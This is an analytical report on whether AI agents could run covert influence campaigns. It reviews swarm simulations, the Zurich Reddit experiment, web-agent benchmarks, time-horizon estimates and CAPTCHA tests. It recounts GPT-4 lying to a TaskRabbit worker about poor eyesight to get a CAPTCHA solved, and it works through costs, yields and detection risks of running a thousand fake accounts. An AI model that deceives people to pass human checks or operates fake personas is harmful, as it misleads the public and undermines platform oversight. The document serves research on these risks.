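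An operator can set limits before leaving an agent unattended. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a message from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity verification. Later tests examine whether agents can support themselves in this way and whether they follow such rules. The matplotlib operator's written instructions apparently discouraged restraint.

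Websites can also require a person to take responsibility for an automated account. GitHub, where the matplotlib agent submitted its code, allows these accounts only if a human accepts the terms and answers for what the account does. Shambaugh still did not know who that human was, and learned the operator's side only because the operator chose to write to him. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can run many agents and deny owning any of them. Labelling an account as automated would not solve this, because Arkady openly identified itself as an AI agent and still could not name an owner.

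## Experiments with agent-run campaigns, in simulation and on Reddit

Nobody has yet documented a large covert network of agents that coordinated for months without a person directing it. Schroeder and colleagues predicted such networks, which they call malicious AI swarms, in *Science* in January 2026. Three research teams have simulated campaigns of this kind, and a fourth posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether they would change real people's minds.

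### How a swarm would counterfeit agreement

The article defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses in real time. They also need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. This definition covers all five jobs except getting accounts.

A swarm would first map communities and work out what each one believes. It would then place personas in communities that rarely mix, where they would express the same view in each community's style and like each other's posts. Someone who sees apparent conservatives, progressives and football fans agree may conclude that most people hold the view. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Real people who are taken in may then repeat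 the view.

How much a reader should trust agreement among commenters depends on whether the commenters are independent. If a commenter is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, twelve independent endorsements should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130. If one operator runs all twelve accounts, their endorsements together should multiply the odds by 1.5 at most. They are no evidence at all if the operator would have promoted the claim whether or not it was true. A reader who mistakes the operator's accounts for twelve independent people will be far too confident in the claim.

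The article also suggests that swarms could run millions of small tests of different messages and spread the most successful ones at machine speed, provided they get enough feedback. An operator needs about 3,800 views of each of two messages to reliably tell a 3% response rate from a 2% one, so a million such tests would take more than seven billion views. Most of the networks described earlier had trouble getting anyone to respond at all, so the audience, rather than the speed of the software, would probably limit the testing.

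Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and say they depend on how platforms recommend and moderate posts.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

Coordination without a commander is the easiest part of the prediction to test in a simulation. For *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3. The team, based largely at the University of Southern California, assigned ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only those ten had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

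The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the ten campaign agents had the same goal but did not have each other's names. In the second, their instructions listed their teammates. In the third, they also held a private strategy session every five rounds. They received figures on how their posts had done, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into five strategies for all ten to follow.

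| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that were of teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links among campaign agents that they used | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity in what campaign agents reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

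Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling the agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as holding strategy sessions did. If that holds more widely, an operator would not need a command structure that investigators could discover. On some measures, though, the sessions had little room to improve coordination. For example, ten agents can form only 90 one-way links with each other, and these agents were already using about 80 once they had the names.

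The first column may be the most surprising. Only nine of the 49 other accounts were teammates, so an agent that reposted accounts at random would pick a teammate 18% of the time. The agents picked teammates 82% of the time without being given any names. But their job was to spread a hashtag that, at first, appeared only in their teammates' posts, so they could recognize teammates by it. Real operators can also use a shared marker, but it makes their accounts easier for investigators to find.

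It is also somewhat unclear what the second condition tested. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the agents received no explicit coordination guidelines, but in the appendix they say the second set of instructions added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the improvement came from naming the teammates and telling the agents to work together, which is a less striking result.

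The agents were less autonomous than the paper suggests. According to the appendix, a random number generator determined whether an agent posted, reposted, commented or followed someone, and the model produced the content. The agents' recorded explanations include reasons for reposting particular teammates, so the model evidently had some influence over which posts they shared. The grade for choosing actions is therefore "script and model".

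The campaign's agents made up a fifth of the population, and each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round, so ordinary users could hardly avoid the campaign's posts. Over 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after at most ten exposures. The researchers did not measure opinions and caution that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement with the campaign.

### Larger campaigns and the work left to agents

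The *Science* article recommended simulation as a way to study swarms before they appear. Schroeder and two co-authors then helped build a much larger simulation. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 ordinary users, called civilians, and 1,000 campaign agents. The whole simulation ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

*How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, by Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher affiliated with King's College London, describes a campaign run by AI agents. People chose which opinion to change, in which direction, and what the agents were allowed to do. An AI manager then reviewed progress and issued guidance, and the campaign agents acted on it without anyone approving individual posts. For each action, an agent received a limited view of the platform. One request to the model selected an action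 from a permitted list, and a second wrote any text.

The agents had more autonomy than in any influence operation described so far, but the simulation supplied the accounts and moved the campaign through ten fixed phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. In the first phase, for example, agents could study the population but not post. A control program checked every proposed action before it took effect.

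The most valuable help the manager received was summaries of how the civilians' opinions were changing. Seeing these changes directly makes it far easier to adapt a campaign, but real operators can't see them. An operator on X can count likes and replies, but the likes may come from people who already agreed with the post, and the replies from people who hated it.

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) left the model much less to decide. They built three campaigns from DISARM, a public catalogue of techniques used in influence operations, and ran them in networks of 1,000 agents. The first introduced a new story about immigration. The second amplified whichever story already dominated a discussion of China, Europe and the United States. The third identified the dominant story in a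 discussion of the war in Ukraine and promoted a competing story in replies to posts that supported the dominant one.

In all three campaigns, a fixed program controlled when an account read, posted, replied or shared, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text. In the second and third, Gemini also identified the dominant story and checked whether each new post matched it closely enough to trigger a response. The researchers call this design hybrid, not fully autonomous.

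| Experiment | Getting accounts | Keeping personas consistent | Choosing actions | Writing messages | Adapting to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | Supplied | Script and model | Script and model | Model | Model |
| IO Factory | Supplied | Script and model | Model, within fixed phases | Model | Model |
| DISARM campaigns | Supplied | Script and model | Script, with a model judging posts | Model | None reported |
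| Reddit experiment | Probably person | Unknown | Unknown; a person approved each comment | Model | Unknown |

None of the three simulated platforms is described as banning accounts or asking them to prove anything. IntelEye lost the use of nine in ten of its accounts, whatever the reason, and a simulated campaign with similar losses might go quite differently. Olejnik and colleagues list moderation as something to add in future studies.

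### How simulated people changed their minds

In IO Factory, a formula changed the civilians' opinions. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for, say, trust in Russia. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, the model rated it, and the software calculated a change in the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's responsiveness × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the rater's confidence

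In an invented example, a pro-Russian post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1 and the rater's confidence is 0.8. With the other factors at 1, the civilian's score rises by 0.024. The repetition weight shrinks when the same civilian sees the same post again. If it halves each time, the third viewing adds 0.006.

To isolate the campaign's effect, the researchers ran the same population with and without the campaign agents, then subtracted the change in attitudes without them from the change with them. They did this 13 times for each of two designs. In the first, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. In the second, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant.

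The scores moved by only 1% to 3% of the scale, which is small for such a heavy campaign. There was one campaign agent for every ten civilians, which would mean a million accounts in a country of ten million people. About half the civilians interacted with a campaign account. On average, the software evaluated about 50 exposures per civilian for each of the first two opinions and 60 for the third.

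The size of the effects means little in any case, because the researchers chose the update rate, and doubling it would have roughly doubled the effects. The formula also nearly determined their direction in advance. A post that the model rates as pro-Russian can raise a civilian's trust in Russia or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. Real readers can react with hostility, as the Internet Research Agency's staff found. Adding 1,000 agents told to post pro-Russian material should therefore raise the score unless they fail to post it or nobody sees it. The result is decent evidence that the agents could keep a campaign on message and get it in front of people, but it doesn't show that the campaign would persuade them.

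Another limitation, which matters more for the swarm argument, is that the formula has no term for the number of people who seem to agree. Ten different posts from one account have the same effect as one post from each of ten accounts, as long as the civilian trusts the accounts equally and the posts get the same ratings. The simulation therefore leaves out false consensus, the mechanism at the centre of the *Science* article.

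Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness. Olejnik's own description of the work goes further, calling a larger run with up to 100,000 simulated users consistent with the main results. The paper presents that run as a test of whether the system works at that scale and relies on the smaller runs for evidence of opinion change. Olejnik also writes that the system works across model families, but the paper reports only preliminary runs with other models and does not claim that the agents would behave in the same way.

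Buitrago López and colleagues used a model, rather than a fixed formula, to estimate what each simulated person believed. The model received the person's profile and the posts that person had read, then answered five questions about whether the campaign's story was true. The model can weigh the posts in any way, including by how many accounts agree, but its answers are only predictions of how someone would respond after reading them. The researchers did not compare these answers with those of real people.

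The campaign's share of the accounts ranged from 4% to 45%, with five runs at each setting. A user counted as reached after reading a single message. With 4% of the accounts, or about 40, the campaign that replied to existing posts reached more than 90% of the other users in four of the five runs. The campaign with a new story needed 30% of the accounts to reach more than 80% of the other users. Campaigns that join an existing discussion evidently find an audience more easily than those that start one.

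The amplifying campaign reached over 80% of users at every size, but agreement rose almost as much without it. The replying campaign had the strongest effect, reversing a similar rise. It isn't clear how much of that effect came from the method, because each campaign had a different subject. A story about the war in Ukraine may be easier to undermine than one about China, at least with Gemini.

### The Reddit experiment

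Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Users post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum's moderators later listed 13 accounts used in the experiment, not counting others that Reddit had already removed.

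The model wrote all the comments, and in some it invented a personal history to suit the argument. One account posed as a male victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, so the experiment is a poor example of unattended operation. But the checking may not have taken long. They posted 1,700 comments over four months, or about 14 a day. At two minutes per comment, one person could review them in about half an hour a day.

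In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a like, because the person awarding it says the comment changed their view. But it may reflect politeness or a minor concession, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The forum also attracts people who are willing to be persuaded. It is also hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented personal histories, since people may defer to someone who appears to have experienced what they are discussing.

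The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and its members had come to argue with people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would take legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so the only one of these four experiments to involve real people's opinions was never peer reviewed.

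Even if the result is accurate, it does not test the swarm argument, because the accounts persuaded people by arguing with them one at a time and did not pretend to be a crowd that agreed.

### Whether such campaigns change opinion

In October 2026, DiResta accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but wrote that questions remain about whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Most real operations reach few people, which somewhat supports that doubt.

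Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the best-known evidence that online influence campaigns may have little effect. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But limited labour would explain a shortage of posts better than it explains why so few users saw most of them. Showing more posts to the same users might change nothing, although agents that can join unfamiliar communities might reach the rest.

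The article adds that the Russian operation also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt what they read. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because almost any outcome would count as success, whether people believe the campaign or investigators expose it. The claim about distrust needs its own measure, such as whether people who learn of a campaign become less willing to believe genuine posts. Harassment is a clearer case of harm without persuasion, because a thousand abusive personas could drive a journalist offline without changing anyone's opinion.

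Experiments provide good evidence that models can persuade people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. The AI models moved people's views about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside such studies. One likely reason is that study participants have agreed to a conversation, while a persona on X first has to get a stranger to reply. Like the Reddit experiment, these studies also test how well arguments persuade people, so strong results would not show that a false crowd persuades anyone.

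A third possibility is that propaganda changes what people talk about without changing their beliefs. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who measured this for a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign's operators invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spent extravagantly, and paid influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeated them.

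Warren and Linvill studied 11 of these false stories, each with a distinctive word that made it possible to track. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. For each story, they measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for about 8% of the posts about him on average.

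That is a large effect, and Linvill argues that it can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. But a count like this includes people who mock or debunk the story, and possibly some of the campaign's own accounts. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that nobody noticed are less likely to be well documented. The campaign relied on influencers with existing audiences, not on agents, so it supports the view that reaching people matters more than producing posts.

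### Measurements that could separate the two views

Schroeder and colleagues' central claim could be tested with volunteers, without deceiving the public. Everyone would read the same ten comments in favour of an unfamiliar policy, but the comments would appear to come from one person for one group and from ten people for another. Researchers would then ask them what they thought of the policy and how many other people they believed supported it. If ten names changed both answers more than one name did, false consensus would have an effect of its own. If only the second answer changed, a swarm could mislead people about public opinion without changing their own opinions, and both sides would be partly right.

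Laboratory experiments can't show how much of this effect remains when people see the posts in a busy feed. To measure that, a platform that had just discovered a network could hide its posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them, then survey both halves before removing the accounts. This would leave some people exposed for longer than necessary, so the platform would have to keep the delay short and test only networks that post mild content.

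A survey needs many respondents to detect a small effect. If the true effect is 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, as in IO Factory, and answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the survey would need about 5,800 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If only one respondent in ten had seen the campaign, the average effect would fall to 0.013 points and the survey would need about 580,000 people in each half. A campaign with no detectable effect may therefore still have had a small effect on the few people who saw the posts, and only the platform knows who they were.

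Platforms have instead been cutting access to data, which DiResta says has made claims about online manipulation harder to investigate. *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes on Yandex* (Heer, 2026) quotes DiResta on a viral claim that Russian bots had vanished after Ukraine struck a Russian company's data centres. Much of the apparent support for that claim came from people's impressions that social media felt different.

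## How well agents carry out ordinary tasks on websites

In the three simulations, the software supplied the accounts and carried out the actions agents chose, but on a real platform an agent has to find the right button and notice when a click does nothing. Researchers began testing language-model agents on realistic websites in 2023, when the best one completed about one task in seven. By late summer 2026, the best agent completed nearly every task on one test that uses live sites, but on a test of longer tasks even a leading model finished fewer than half of them.

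### How a web agent works

A web agent works in a loop. Software sends the model the goal, the current page and a list of the actions taken so far. The model outputs one action, such as clicking a button, typing text or going back a page. The software performs that action in a browser and sends the model the result. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

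A web page can be given to the model in several forms. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, and the model has to specify the point on the screen to click. The page's underlying code contains more detail but is very long. The accessibility tree is a shortened version of that code that lists the useful elements with their roles and text. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave every element a number, so a model could put an item in a shopping basket by outputting a command to click element 1582, which is easier than locating the right point on a screenshot.

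### WebArena: copies of websites

Zhou and colleagues built working copies of an online shop, a forum like Reddit, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, and filled them with data from real sites. They wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates. Some of the tasks resemble the work of running accounts. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site that matches the user's account on another. In one task, it must ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York City.

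A program checks only the result, not the steps the agent took. For the forum task, it opens the latest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". For questions, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and sometimes a second model checks whether the two mean the same thing. These checks are easy to run and repeat, but a post that readers would easily recognise as a bot's can still pass if it contains the right words.

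The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. When its instructions allowed it to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. It was also inconsistent on near-identical tasks, completing every version for only 4 of 61 templates. That would be a serious weakness for an operator, who needs the same task done repeatedly with different names.

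*WebATLAS* (2025) cites the students' 78% score as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be done, and uses a checked subset of 165 tasks instead. Some tasks may well be broken, but Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread instructions and incomplete work, so a careful person could probably score above 78%.

### Online-Mind2Web and OSWorld-Verified

Online-Mind2Web is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Easy tasks take up to 5 steps, and hard ones take 11 or more. A made-up example is finding the cheapest used car within 50 miles that has four doors and was built after 2021. Researchers cannot inspect a live site's database to see what an agent did, so either a person judges the run or a model judges it from the most important screenshots.

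*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced the test and found that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. The agents mishandled numbers and dates, explored too little and relied too much on keyword searches. Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 22 evaluations on the test. The best result was 42.3%, from an agent running on GPT-5. Running all 300 tasks cost $171, or 57 cents per attempt and $1.35 per success. A different agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower and cost nine times as much. By August 2026, an agent called Hark had reached 97.7%, as judged by people, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*.

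*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on whole computers, with 369 tasks that involve office programs, files and code as well as browsers. In one, the agent must update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions from a folder. After each task, a script checks the state of the computer. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version whose maintainers run the agents themselves under consistent conditions. On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score among models that work only through the screen (86.0%), and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent has the highest score overall (90.2%).

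| Benchmark | Setting | Tasks | Early score | Best score listed in August 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of sites | 812 | 14% (GPT-4) | Not on Yutori's list | 78% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | 300 | About 30% (most agents) | 97.7% (Hark) | Not given |
| OSWorld-Verified | Whole computers | 369 | About 12% on the original version | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent); 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | About 72% on the original version |

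The human figure for OSWorld comes from the uncorrected tasks, so the best agents may outperform people by less than the table suggests. The lists also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and all models released since.

### Longer workflows

As agents began to score highly on short tests, researchers wrote longer ones. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows with many checkpoints each, and its longer track allows 500 steps. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint an agent passes, while a strict score counts only workflows in which it passes them all. An agent that passed nine out of ten checkpoints in every workflow would have a partial score of 90% and a strict score of zero.

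OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. On the strict measure, which counts only finished workflows, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first at 41.7%, but it has scores for only two models. The gap between the measures is proportionally larger for weaker models. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus 21.5% with partial credit but 2.8% for finished workflows (three out of 108).

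The measure that matters to an operator depends on the task. An agent that fails at the last step of a registration creates no account, but one that likes nine of the ten posts on its list has completed most of its task.

OpenAI ran Astra on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without an internet connection, so Astra's score is weak evidence of how well it handles live websites. MyPCBench is closer to account work. It gives the agent the computer of one invented user, with a consistent identity, a history and logged-in accounts, and sets 184 tasks across 17 web applications. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the tasks perfectly, according to its developer or tester. The top score in July on WeaveBench, which has 114 long tasks that mix clicking with running code, was 41.2%.

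None of these tests has an agent, or a team of agents, work many accounts in parallel.

### METR's measure of task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time to measure how difficult a task an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on each task, has an agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 40 hours.

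In early 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

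The curve also gives a rough idea of success on shorter tasks:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope, β, averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. If that still holds and the horizon is 40 hours, an agent would succeed on about 65% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of 8-hour tasks. It would reach 98% only on tasks of about 27 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for success rates that high, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

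### Why a week of programming may not mean a week of browsing

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks and found that time horizons on WebArena and OSWorld were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks are one possible reason, as the OSWorld team found them in 75% of the failures it examined. But they may not explain the low scores on WebArena, where agents could choose elements from a list.

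If the same ratio applied today, a 40-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to 24 to 60 minutes on tasks done through a computer screen. The OSWorld-Verified scores lead to a similar estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks. Putting that time and Claude Fable 5's 86% into the formula gives a horizon of about 15 minutes. Both estimates are far below 40 hours, though they are crude, because the ratio dates from March 2025 and the second calculation treats every task as if it had the median length.

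The time a short task takes a person may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most web benchmarks have tasks near the short end of that 2-to-30-minute range. If web tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement in a model could greatly lengthen its apparent horizon on the web.

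Another difference is that a programmer's agent can run its code and see whether it works. Developers can train models on thousands of such problems because a computer can mark the answers. It is harder to mark a decision about which stranger's post to answer. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

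Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are shorter even within technical work when the tasks come from real jobs. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that OpenAI estimates for its own internal work. The true gap may be smaller, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. An operator who expected agents to manage accounts for a week because they can program for a week would likewise be assuming that performance on one kind of task carries over to another.

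### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98^50). At 99.8% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
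| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that looks dependable on a ten-step form can therefore be almost useless over 500 steps. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents can go back and try again. An agent that gets 98% of steps right, and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.8% right and never recovers. It succeeds on about 90% of 50-step tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspected that poor recovery was one of the main reasons GPT-4 did so badly.

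The success rate per step also affects how much supervision the accounts need. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, one in ten got stuck each day and needed a three-minute repair. That is roughly the rate expected if each account takes 50 steps a day and each step succeeds 99.8% of the time. At 98%, about 636 accounts would get stuck each day, and repairs would take 32 hours of work a day instead of five. Including two hours for approving plans, the operator would manage about 30 accounts per person-hour instead of 143.

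### A thousand accounts

An operator who wants several hundred accounts may not bother to fix failed attempts, because it doesn't matter which ones succeed, whereas someone who asks an agent to book a flight needs that particular booking. IntelEye, for example, carried on after most of the accounts it had bought failed. At a 36% success rate, 1,000 attempts would yield about 360 accounts. The attempts would cost $570 at 57 cents each, which is what the GPT-5 agent cost per attempt on Online-Mind2Web in 2025.

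Time isn't much of an obstacle either. Astra took about 40 minutes per workflow on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate, 28 copies of the agent could run a thousand workflows in about a day.

METR regards 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split them up. By the same reasoning, liking a post from each of 1,000 accounts is a very short task done 1,000 times, so an agent with a modest time horizon could do a great deal of this work.

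But the yield of 360 assumes that the attempts fail independently, in which case the total will nearly always be between 330 and 395. Attempts on the same website are unlikely to be fully independent. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a site's registration form is a task the agent always fails, all 1,000 attempts will fail and retrying will waste money. They will all succeed if the form is a task the agent always completes. The average success rate across many sites is therefore an unreliable predictor of the result of 1,000 attempts on one site.

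A mistake that doesn't stop an account can be worse for the operator than one that does. If 1,000 agents with the same model and instructions all misread a new profile question in the same way, their accounts keep working, but an investigator who notices one odd answer can search for the others. The shared mistake connects them, and Meta found networks partly through connections between accounts.

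Rare mistakes become frequent when agents run many accounts. If each account takes 20 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 would expose the network to anyone who noticed it, a single account makes such a mistake about once every 500 days, while a thousand accounts make two a day. To have a 90% chance of getting through a month without one, the operator would need an error rate of about one in 5.7 million actions. No benchmark with a few hundred tasks can measure an error that rare. Most such mistakes will go unnoticed, so real networks can survive with much worse agents, but each added account increases the risk to every account already in the network.

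### What the benchmarks leave out

Zhou and colleagues copied websites partly because real ones use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. An agent that fills in every field correctly on a copied site may still fail to open an account on the real one. Online-Mind2Web uses live sites, but its tasks include finding a product or a timetable, and site owners have much less reason to object to that than to an agent opening a hundred accounts.

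The tests are also short compared with the life of a persona. WebArena includes scripts that reset every site to its starting state, so an agent never has to stay consistent with what it posted last week. A persona that posts 20 times a day for six months leaves about 3,600 posts, any of which may contradict another. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work when it writes software, and the same feature might help it keep track of what a persona has claimed. MyPCBench gives the agent a finished identity, which is easier to use than it is to keep an identity believable while other people ask it questions.

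These benchmarks also don't test coordination. Each agent has one user and one goal, and what other agents have done doesn't matter. In a network of accounts, a comment that would be harmless from one account can look suspicious if forty others have just posted something similar. A checker that scores each post separately would miss this.

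## Tests of identity checks, self-support and misuse on request

General web benchmarks use harmless tasks and mostly leave out the puzzles that keep bots off websites. An agent running fake accounts would have to get through checks meant for people, earn money if nobody funded it, and carry out the work rather than refuse it. Separate tests cover these requirements, beginning with a 2023 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.

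### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In the popular version of the story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. That did happen, but the evaluators' own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had. (ARC Evals later became METR.)

GPT-4's initial instructions were to hire a person to open an account for it on another website, because it could not solve CAPTCHAs. It had a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250, but no working browser. A researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it in text.

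GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could help. The worker solved one puzzle, then asked jokingly whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the next puzzle too, but GPT-4 stopped to leave a five-star review and a 10% tip, and the puzzle expired before it returned to the login page. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never logged in.

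GPT-4's lie is the most informative part of the test, because nobody had suggested it. Getting the account is graded "person and model", though, and the people did the harder share. The researchers deliberately helped so they could explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, so the test can't show what GPT-4 could have done alone. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used a stricter method, stepping in only to get past refusals and not helping agents that got stuck. They named the wider set of abilities that concerned them "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

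### Scores on CAPTCHAs

Models can now see images and use a browser, so researchers can test them on CAPTCHAs directly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and the best averaged 90% on clean pages. They then made the test harder by surrounding the puzzle with distracting content, using more difficult versions, or checking the record of how the agent had worked as well as its answer.

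| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
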